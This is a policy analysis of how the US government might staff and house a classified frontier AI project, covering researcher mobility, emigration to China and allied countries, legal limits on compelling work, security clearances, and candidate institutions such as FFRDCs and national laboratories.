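Percentages can understate the effect of a few departures. One of the ten returnees was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI in China. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the newest Kimi model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Nothing suggests that the China Initiative drove Yang out, and he might have gone anyway because China had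 become a good place to start an AI company.

Not everyone thinks such losses are serious. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that journalists focus on why famous scientists leave and rarely ask how much the United States loses. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, worries that departing scientists take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which research questions are worth asking.

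The classic case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held a clearance during the Second World War though he was not a citizen, and went to Germany with the US military in 1945 to question Nazi rocket engineers. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the FBI questioned him about Communist gatherings he had allegedly attended in the 1930s, and the Army withdrew his clearance. He denied having been a Communist.

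Qian could no longer do much of his work and decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government moved to deport him but refused to let him leave because of what he knew. He spent five years under restrictions in the Los Angeles area, until the government released him in 1955 during talks over American prisoners in China. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep him, called the government's handling of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead China's missile program.

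China would probably have built missiles without Qian Xuesen, especially since the Soviet Union supplied designs and training in the late 1950s. He might also have gone home eventually, because he had family there. But he had been trying to become an American, and losing his clearance is the most obvious reason he changed his mind. Delaying his departure for five years also did little good, because his ability to organize and teach didn't go out of date.

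### What this means for vetting

The security clearance form asks for much more information than a grant application does, and lying on it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. People who already avoid applying for grants because they fear making a mistake on a form would have more reason to avoid applying for a clearance.

A naturalised researcher who applies for a clearance also takes some risk of losing her citizenship. In 2026 the hospital researchers Zhou and Chen lost theirs, and *'Lack of moral character'* (Razdan 2026) ties the case to the administration's goal of "maximally pursuing" such revocations wherever the law allows. They had committed a serious crime, so a researcher who has done nothing wrong is in a very different position. Still, a clearance form would give the government a second set of answers to compare with those on her citizenship application,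 and an anxious applicant might prefer not to fill one in.

The government could lower this risk with little effort. The adjudication guidelines already give applicants credit for promptly correcting an omission before investigators raise it. A project could add a written promise, along the lines of Olsen's 2022 policy, that honest mistakes on the form would not lead to prosecution. The promise would help only if researchers believed it would outlast a change of attorney general.

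The evidence is a weaker guide to how many AI researchers would refuse. Xie and colleagues surveyed university faculty but not people in industry, while Jia and colleagues studied biomedical scientists. Both studies measured reactions to criminal cases and lost funding. Being denied a clearance is less serious, provided the researcher can return to similarly interesting unclassified work. The gap between intentions and behavior is also large. Sixty-one percent of the faculty had thought about leaving, but only 13 percent of the NeurIPS group were abroad six years later, and some of them would have left anyway.

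The fact that 87 percent stayed is weak evidence that researchers would also tolerate a classified project, because the China Initiative left them free to work on the best models at American companies. A single national project would close that work to every non-citizen among them and to any citizen who failed the vetting. Sheehan told Nikkei that nobody can know how many Chinese researchers are spying, but that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of US AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine a theft large enough to match that contribution. His comparison may understate the value of a single stolen training method, which can save a rival years of work. But the people excluded from a national project would already know many such methods, and unlike the 87 percent who stayed, they would have lost their main professional reason to stay.

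## Where could researchers who refuse go?

A researcher who turned down a classified AI project could find plenty of other work if the project were one cleared team inside one company. She would have far fewer choices if the government reserved large training runs for a single national project, because nobody else in the United States could then do frontier research. The government could limit what she did with her knowledge, but it has almost no power to make her take the job.

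### How often researchers already move

Frontier researchers change employers often, even without secrecy to drive them out. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a large database of careers, measured the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). Anthropic kept 80 percent, Google DeepMind 78, OpenAI 67 and Meta 64, which amounts to losses of 11 to 20 percent a year. The figures cover all employees, not only researchers, and end before Meta's hiring spree in the summer of 2025.

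More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

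A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if people leave it often. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 percent a year. With 5.7 hires per departure, that growth implies yearly departures equal to about a fifth of the staff at the start of the year. The same calculation for Anthropic, which has grown by 152 percent a year, gives about 7 percent. These are rough estimates because they combine one year's ratio with a growth rate averaged over several years, but the OpenAI figure is close to SignalFire's.

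Most of this movement is between a few American companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. A national project that absorbed those labs would remove the destinations that at least 60 percent of those people chose.

Researchers move partly for money, but also for computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some also expect AI to automate much of their work and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. Secrecy may matter too. DeepMind's ratio fell while the lab was tightening its publication rules, which included a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But DeepMind was also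 moving people from open-ended research to its Gemini models, and rivals were offering shares that would soon be worth a lot, so it is unclear how many people left because of the publication rules.

### Staying in the United States

Unclassified work at the same company would be the easiest alternative. If the cleared team did only code-breaking, an objector could join another group and keep her salary, shares and visa sponsor. But if the contract covered the company's most advanced models, she might be left improving products built on older ones. Ambitious researchers would probably not do that for long.

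Another lab would usually want to hire a researcher who refuses. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the industry has grown by 23 percent a year since 2022. A researcher on an H-1B visa can change jobs if the new company files a petition for her. If she resigns first, she normally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country, so she has more reason than a citizen to secure her next job before refusing.

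Well-known researchers can also raise money for their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Keeping such a company together is harder. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. By August 2026 four of its co-founders had left within a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

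Universities offer the most freedom to publish but the least computing power. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 advanced Nvidia chips for AI research, while the largest companies now train on hundreds of thousands. Academics could still do useful work on models whose weights anyone can download, such as studying how they work, testing their safety or adapting them to new tasks. The best of these models are only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. But academics couldn't train a frontier model from scratch, which is what many lab researchers do now.

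### Allied countries and the Gulf

London, DeepMind's home, is the strongest option outside the United States and China. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, left to found Ineffable Intelligence there. Nolan reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is now valued at $5.1 billion. Public money is much scarcer. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) describes Britain's Global Talent Fund as part of an effort to recruit leading researchers. The fund has £54 million, about a fifteenth of what Silver's company raised. Britain's Global Talent visa does not require a job offer and lets a researcher's spouse work. In the United States, the spouse of an H-1B holder can usually work only after the family's green card application has reached a certain stage.

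Openings elsewhere vary more:

- In France, Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Zeki names it, with Anthropic, as a main beneficiary of DeepMind's shrinking share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.
- Canada's government announced C$1.7 billion in late 2025 to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, and promised a faster path to residence for people with American H-1B visas. Cohere, its best-known language model company, is much smaller than the American labs.
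- Switzerland has large corporate research offices in Zurich and a public supercomputer, Alps, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. It limits the number of work permits for people from outside Europe.
- The Gulf states have money and electricity. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough for millions of chips. A researcher with a same-sex partner would be unlikely to move there, because the country criminalizes gay relationships.

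These options depend on the United States more than they seem to. Most of the Zurich offices, and DeepMind, belong to American companies, which a national project could order to stop frontier work abroad. Independent companies such as Mistral and Ineffable would still need American-designed chips, and the Gulf campuses need export licenses to get them. If Britain joined the coalition that Aschenbrenner wants, the secrecy rules might apply in London too. Someone who refused could probably find good research work at an independent lab in an allied country, but perhaps not a model as strong as those at her old lab.

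### China

China is the only country outside the United States with several independent companies near the frontier, so it is the most serious alternative for Chinese citizens if American labs shut them out. Chinese companies already recruit in the United States. Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Ant Group and others had stands at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance said, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so some researchers could work for it without leaving the country, at least until a national project closed the field to private companies.

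A few senior people have already gone to China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. In November 2026, 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026) relayed a report that Wang Ruochen, who had led work on ChatGPT's voice feature, had also returned to China, though talk of a job at Tencent was unconfirmed. These moves count against Fortune's claim in January that Chinese labs don't compete for the same talent pool, but they are too few to show how large the overlap is.

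The best evidence on who builds China's models comes from Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap, capable models surprised American companies in early 2025. The original study, a collaboration with Stanford HAI, covered the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers. An update published in June 2026 covers 356 researchers credited on seven papers.

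Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had worked or studied at a US institution. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most are now in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China. Length of stay did not predict whether someone went back.

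Johnston and Zegart conclude that America trains researchers who leave. Their data can't show how often that happens, because they started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek. A researcher who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google would never appear in the sample. The NeurIPS group, 87 percent of whom were still at US institutions six years later, is a better guide to the rate. The DeepSeek study does show that a lab can reach the frontier with a staff that mostly never left China, so a researcher who refused and left San Francisco for such a lab would be joining an already capable team.

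China's government offers money as well. It stopped promoting its Thousand Talents Plan, which recruited scientists from abroad, after American investigators began to examine participants. Reuters (2023), drawing on three sources and more than 500 government documents, found that a quieter successor, Qiming, offered help with buying a home and signing bonuses that were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Most recruits had studied at leading American universities, and their names do not appear on official websites, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secretly Strives to Secure Overseas Semiconductor Talent Amid US Pressure*. The bonus would tempt a professor more than an OpenAI employee, whose average stock award is about $1.5 million. According to Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the city of Beijing has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit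 1,000 top scientists in AI and other fields, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells intelligence on such programs to companies, so it has an interest in making the programs look threatening.

China's K visa, which the State Council (2025) created with effect from October 2025, is for young foreign scientists and engineers. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). They don't need a Chinese employer or an invitation, and they may start a business (Beijing Municipal Government, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*). Chinese citizens don't need the visa, but it could help those who have become Americans, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and treats people who settle abroad and take another citizenship as foreigners. The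 researcher from Shanghai would therefore need a visa to return if she became an American and then failed her vetting.

Few researchers without family or language ties to China are likely to move there. Being shut out of American labs would give those with such ties a much stronger reason to move than anything the China Initiative did.

### Leaving the field

Some researchers would stop building models. Those who have sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can go years without a salary. On October 5, 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises the interviews in Chinese. One of the eight, Jacob Coxon, worked on making models more capable at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May and quit four months later because the next models frightened him. Others had gone into independent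 auditing of AI companies or public advocacy. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes an earlier group of safety researchers who resigned publicly in February.

Auditing would be an awkward alternative for researchers who refuse to join a classified project, because examining the project's models would require the same clearance they had declined to seek. Advocacy, teaching or work on the economic effects of AI would remain open to everyone, including green card holders, though someone on a work visa would still need an employer to sponsor the new job.

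### How the form of the project changes the choice

The table assumes that a national project would come with a ban on large training runs by anyone else. Congress would probably have to pass that ban, since no existing statute clearly lets a president impose it.

| Alternative | One cleared team | Contractor program at leading labs | National monopoly on large training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
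| Same company, unclassified work | Open | Open, away from the best models | Products and small models only |
| Another US company or startup | Open | Open until rivals sign similar contracts | Small models only |
| US university | Open | Open | Open for small-scale research |
| Lab in an allied country | Open | Open, with possible limits at American-owned offices | Open only if the country stays outside the project |
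| China | Open, with legal risk | Open, with more legal risk | Open, with the most legal risk |
| Another field | Open | Open | Open |

The middle column is the least stable. If only OpenAI signed a contract covering its best models, its objectors could go to Anthropic, and Anthropic would gain staff by staying out. The government would then have a reason to sign up the remaining labs, and each new contract would leave objectors with one fewer place to go. A researcher who refused at the last lab to sign would have about as few domestic choices as under a monopoly.

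### Can the government make someone work?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would not let a president conscript researchers. The Act, which is the law behind the "DX rating" in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal, lets a president put government orders first only for contracts "other than contracts of employment". A president could order a lab to supply a model to the Pentagon, but the lab's engineers could still resign.

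The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished involuntary servitude, is a further barrier to forcing researchers to work, and American courts won't order an employee to keep working for an employer. Military conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1918, but Congress would have to pass a new law to restart it. The agency that would run a draft keeps a standby plan for calling up doctors and nurses. A similar plan for AI researchers is conceivable, though it's hard to see how officials would get original research out of draftees.

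### Limits on what a refuser can do with her knowledge

The government has more power over information. A researcher who worked on the project and then left would be bound for life by her nondisclosure agreement. One who refused at the start would not have signed one, but she would know methods that her lab might later bring under a government contract. It is unclear how the law would treat that knowledge. The Espionage Act covers "information relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified, but prosecutors have rarely tried to apply it to ideas developed for a private company.

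The government could use secrecy orders to control some AI research outside a classified program. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency says that publishing it would harm national security. The order can cover work the government did not fund, it lasts a year at a time, and breaking it can mean two years in prison. Roughly 6,000 were in force in the mid-2020s. In 1978 the office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it after a public outcry. Because the process starts with a patent application, researchers who never file for a patent on a training method would not come to the office's attention.

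Under the "born secret" doctrine, nuclear weapons design is secret no matter who works it out. In 1979 the government used the doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication for months, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar material. No appeals court decided whether the doctrine is consistent with free speech. An AI version would be much harder to apply, because thousands of people in dozens of countries already use the same basic methods and could not know which improvements had become American secrets.

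Export rules would still apply to researchers who moved abroad, because teaching controlled technology to colleagues in London is an export, just as teaching it to foreign nationals in San Francisco is a "deemed export". But most of a researcher's know-how may not count as controlled. A 2022 Commerce Department rule restricts the work itself. According to Asia Business Daily, it effectively barred US citizens and permanent residents from working for advanced chip companies in China. Under a similar rule for AI labs, naturalised Americans could not work for Chinese labs without giving up their citizenship or breaking the law. The rule would not apply to a Chinese citizen who had given up her green card.

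Companies can also sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Such suits can punish people who take files or disclose a specific method, but they rarely keep anyone out of a job, because the 2016 federal trade-secrets law doesn't let a judge block someone's employment merely because of what she knows. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years, which is a much bigger worry than a lawsuit for a researcher moving to a Chinese lab.

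California helps refusers more than any other state where frontier labs operate. Its law has made agreements not to work for a competitor void since 1872, apart from narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Fortune (2025) lists "strict noncompetes" among the ways AI companies hold on to researchers, but these mainly bind people outside California. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing London staff on paid leave for up to a year. Nevada also enforces reasonable ones, so researchers on a project that moved there could lose California's protection, although a California law in force since 2024 declares such agreements void wherever people signed them. According to 不懂經, some labs in California have put pressure on departing employees in another way, by letting them keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to criticise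 the company.

### Visas as leverage

The government has the most leverage over researchers on temporary visas. It can delay a renewal, refuse to let someone back in after a trip, or revoke a visa. Anthropic has warned investors about this risk. But this leverage is a poor way to recruit people, because non-citizens can't join a Top Secret project and a researcher who loses her visa takes her knowledge to another country.

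Policy aimed at other goals can affect the same people, as the H-1B fee shows. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B visas, up from a few thousand dollars. A federal judge voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and an appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Another federal judge, in California, threw out the policies implementing the fee (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

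In September, Trump extended his order on the $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year, although a court had struck down the fee and appeals were pending, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, says the Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, which would avoid one of the legal objections to the first fee.

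The $100,000 fee would not stop a frontier lab from hiring someone it wanted, since it is a fraction of one year's stock award. It would hurt universities and small startups, if it applied to them, because a postdoctoral researcher often earns less than that in a year. Renewals and people already in the country on student visas are exempt, so the fee wouldn't affect most researchers now at the labs. It matters more to someone who refuses to join, takes a job in London and later wants to come back. Her new American employer might have to pay it, unless she qualified for another visa such as the O-1. Companies can also avoid the fee by employing people abroad, and Reuters reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, is expanding in India.

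Officials could instead try to keep researchers in the country. Federal regulations still allow them to stop a non-citizen from leaving if they believe she is likely to disclose national defense information, much as they held Qian Xuesen for five years. Citizens have more protection, but the State Department can revoke their passports on national security grounds. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 in a case brought by Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. Agee kept travelling on papers from Grenada and then Nicaragua.

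## Which institutions could house the work?

The government can't force researchers to join a classified project, so it would have to offer them an employer they would accept. Five kinds of institution already do secret research and could employ them: a government agency, an established defense contractor, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a national laboratory, and a cleared unit inside a frontier lab. The cleared unit would be the easiest to staff, but it could protect only a small part of a lab's work.

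The start times below are rough estimates based on the clearance waits described earlier and on how long similar institutions took to set up.

| Home | Who employs the researcher | Who sponsors the clearance | Pay | Uncleared and foreign colleagues | Time to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agency, such as the NSA | The agency | The agency | Federal scale, with some exceptions | Almost none on the same work | 9–12 months per hire |
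| Established defense contractor | The company | The agency that signs the contract | Set by the company | On separate projects | About 8 months per hire |
| FFRDC, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory | A university or nonprofit | The sponsoring agency | Often above the federal scale, without shares | Few | About 8 months at an existing center, two years or more at a new one |
| National laboratory, such as Los Alamos | The company that runs the site | The Energy Department | Often above the federal scale, without shares | Yes, in open areas, but with limits on some nationalities | Unclassified work within weeks, secret work after about 8 months |
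| Cleared unit inside a frontier lab | The lab or its subsidiary | The agency that signs the contract | Lab salary and shares | Yes, elsewhere in the company | About 8 months if the company is already cleared, otherwise a year or more |

### Government agencies

An agency such as the NSA has secure buildings and can sponsor its own staff, so it doesn't need a facility clearance. But it is the hardest institution to recruit for, because federal pay is limited and federal rules could make researchers sell their shares.

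Federal jobs have also become less secure. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico said that the administration had laid off 1,800 Energy Department employees the week before, some of them experts with high-level clearances, and was already trying to get some back. "Why would they want to go back after being treated this way?" he asked. A researcher with offers from several AI companies could reasonably hesitate to join for the same reason.

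Agencies can borrow people instead of hiring them. A 1970 law lets staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers work at an agency for up to four years while staying on their own employer's payroll. It doesn't cover staff of for-profit companies, so it wouldn't help much with researchers at frontier labs.

### FFRDCs

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does long-term research for a government sponsor, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it and employs the staff. It gets more access to government plans and data than contractors usually do. In return, it generally can't compete with private companies for federal contracts.

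MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defense. The laboratory's roughly 4,000 employees work for MIT, and the Defense Department sponsors the laboratory and its clearances. MIT keeps classified research off its main campus so that foreign students and professors can work there freely, while Lincoln's mostly American staff work on an Air Force base half an hour away. An AI company could copy this arrangement, but it would have to decide whether its best ideas went to the classified or the unclassified side.

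The closest precedent for housing frontier AI research is probably the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three small research centers for the NSA, in Princeton, San Diego and Bowie, Maryland. The centers employ mathematicians and computer scientists to work on code-breaking and related problems. The researchers must be US citizens with Top Secret clearances and access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. IDA competes for them with universities, and now with AI companies and hedge funds, even though their best work at IDA may never be published.

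One attraction of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) center in Princeton has been time for open research. Jim Simons, who later founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, joined the center in 1964 for much more than a professor's salary. He could spend up to half his time on his own mathematics, and he published important work in geometry while he was there. IDA fired him in 1968 after he told a reporter that he would work only on his own mathematics until the Vietnam War ended. An AI center could also offer time for open research, which would reduce the harm secrecy does to a researcher's reputation. This would be harder in AI than in geometry, because a researcher's own ideas about training models might be what the center needs to keep secret.

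A new FFRDC would take too long for an urgent project. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced plans for one on cybersecurity in April 2013 and chose an operator in September 2014, about 17 months later. Researchers on a classified project would still need clearances after that. The annual defense spending law has also for many years barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs. Opening an AI division at Lincoln or IDA would be quicker, but Lincoln's whole budget is a little over $1 billion a year, far less than a frontier lab spends on computing alone.

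### The weapons laboratories and the Q clearance

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Most are legally federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons. The University of California still helps run Los Alamos, through a joint company with Texas A&M University and the research nonprofit Battelle. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia.

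The weapons laboratories are used to hiring scientists who don't yet have clearances. A new employee can often start on unclassified work in an open area and move into the secure area when the clearance arrives. This would suit AI researchers better than waiting eight months to start.

Scientists who work on secrets there usually need a Q clearance, which the Energy Department grants under the Atomic Energy Act. It requires the same kind of background investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and a researcher who could get one could probably get the other. They differ mainly in the information they cover:

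- A Top Secret clearance makes someone eligible for ordinary classified information up to that level. It does not by itself open the Energy Department's nuclear weapons data, which the law calls Restricted Data.
- A Q clearance makes someone eligible for both, including Top Secret Restricted Data.

Both also require a need to know, and neither includes access to SCI. A new method of training AI models isn't nuclear weapons data, so an AI researcher would need a Q clearance only because of where she worked or if she was testing what a model could output about nuclear weapons. Appeals also work differently, since an applicant whom the Energy Department turns down can have a hearing before one of its administrative judges.

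### How a company gets cleared

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information on a contract. DCSA also handles these approvals, and it oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to GAO.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the main requirements for companies in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must need the access for a legitimate government purpose. The company must exist under US law and be located in the United States, so Google DeepMind's London company couldn't qualify. Its top manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. DCSA decides which other executives and directors also need clearances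 and which can formally give up access.

A lab cleared to see classified information would need a separate finding that it could protect that information before it stored classified model weights on its own servers. Ordinary commercial data centers also don't meet the requirements for Top Secret work. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and computing capacity for government customers, including at the Top Secret level, and start building in 2026. A classified project could use that capacity, but if the project needed most of it, other agencies would have to wait.

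Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 post for a job board, that nobody outside DCSA knows how long a facility clearance takes on average. DCSA gets about 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and sends back 67 percent of them as incomplete. Jones counts 1,132 facility clearances issued in fiscal year 2025, with 247 cases still pending. Applicants' own preparation accounts for much of the delay.

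A parent company and its subsidiary go through the clearance process separately. A frontier lab could therefore set up a subsidiary for secret work and name someone other than the lab's chief executive as its top manager. DCSA might still decide that the parent needs a clearance, which would have to be at least as high as the subsidiary's. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagines would also need its own clearance, which it could get only if it were a legal entity, such as a corporation.

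### What foreign investors mean for a clearance

DCSA also checks whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, this means a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work, even if it has never used that power. A company under FOCI is ineligible until it agrees to protections that satisfy DCSA.

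The leading labs have large foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese company, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has also invested. Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. None of them controls a lab, so the usual remedies would be fairly mild:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect on access |
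| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | A board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters | No special limit |
| Minority stake with a board seat | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared American outside director | No special limit |
| Effective control | A special security agreement that keeps the investor in a minority on the board | Top Secret, SCI and similar material needs a further government finding |
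| Effective control | A proxy or voting trust, which hands the investor's votes to cleared Americans | No special limit |

*FOCI Update*, a 2023 note by White & Case, a law firm that handles these cases, says DCSA now considers board observers, the partners behind venture funds, and foreign suppliers as well as the size of a stake. That makes AI companies harder to review than their ownership percentages suggest. In a 2025 staff memo that WIRED published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the hope of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company, which is close to what the rules mean by influence.

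In White & Case's experience, reviews involving foreign ownership generally took more than a year. Individual researchers can be vetted during the review, but they can't see anything classified until the company is approved too. Jones adds that DCSA won't give a company an interim clearance until any foreign ownership problem is resolved. In March, an industry representative told a government advisory committee that one question in the paperwork, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months to answer, according to minutes from the Information Security Oversight Office (2026). A lab that sells its models in most of the world has a great many such agreements.

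These delays would matter most for a new company or joint venture. A lab that already does classified work would mainly have to report changes, such as a new foreign investor, or seek approval for a higher level. A joint venture of several labs would bring all their foreign investors into one review.

### What frontier labs already do in secret

Frontier labs have some experience with four of the five homes, though mostly as suppliers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. When OpenAI announced the arrangement in January 2025, it said that some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. In 2024 the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories began testing Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret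 setting to see whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also supplied models for classified networks at the Pentagon or other agencies.

In these arrangements, a company trains a model outside classified programs and the government then uses it in secret. A few company employees need clearances, but the thousands who build the model don't. The labs have learned how to sponsor staff for clearances and work on closed networks, which is useful experience for a cleared unit. But it is little evidence of whether a company could make its central research secret.

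President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to build a combined AI and supercomputing platform to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and advanced materials, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission isn't a classified frontier AI project, though it is often compared with the Manhattan Project.

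Most of the Genesis Mission's work so far applies AI to science. In July the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects from proposals from all 50 states (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath, who puts the whole program at $5 billion (*Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). A second phase added $159 million in October (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The department also reports billions of dollars in partnerships with companies (*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

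Genesis has given the laboratories more money, computers and contacts at AI companies, which a classified project could use. But it hasn't shown that they can hire frontier researchers. A new graduate fellowship aims to train a domestic workforce at the laboratories and in industry (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026), but its first fellows will need years to become experienced researchers.

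### The dispute over Chinese nationals

In January 2026, eleven senators wrote a letter asking for a ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories, mainly to protect Genesis. According to the letter's text in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting green-card holders, were "approved for access to national laboratory sites, information, or technologies" in fiscal year 2024.

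This approval did not give the 3,200 security clearances, though some press reports described it as a clearance. New Kerala, for example, wrote that they had "received clearance to work at these labs". The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) sets the rules for such approvals and covers only unclassified sites, information and technology. An approval may let someone attend a meeting, run an experiment or use a supercomputer from another city.

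Senators Cotton and Mike Lee gave more detail in a second letter in June (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). In fiscal year 2025, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories and held about 1,300 long research assignments there, and the laboratories employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The letter doesn't say how far these groups overlap, so adding the figures would probably count some people twice.

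The senators cite China's security laws and also say the department can't properly vet so many people. Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programs in Trump's first term, told the 2025 Senate hearing that the default should be a ban with waivers. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, also wanted much stronger protection, but she warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China.

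The laboratories' directors had answered similar questions in February 2025, almost a year before the first letter. Zhang (2025), in *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*, reports that Thom Mason of Los Alamos said past spying there had generally involved classified information, which no foreign national can see. The directors of Livermore, Argonne and Idaho said they had no confirmed cases in recent history. These answers reasonably address the risk to secrets, but they don't settle the senators' concern about valuable unclassified research or rule out undetected spying.

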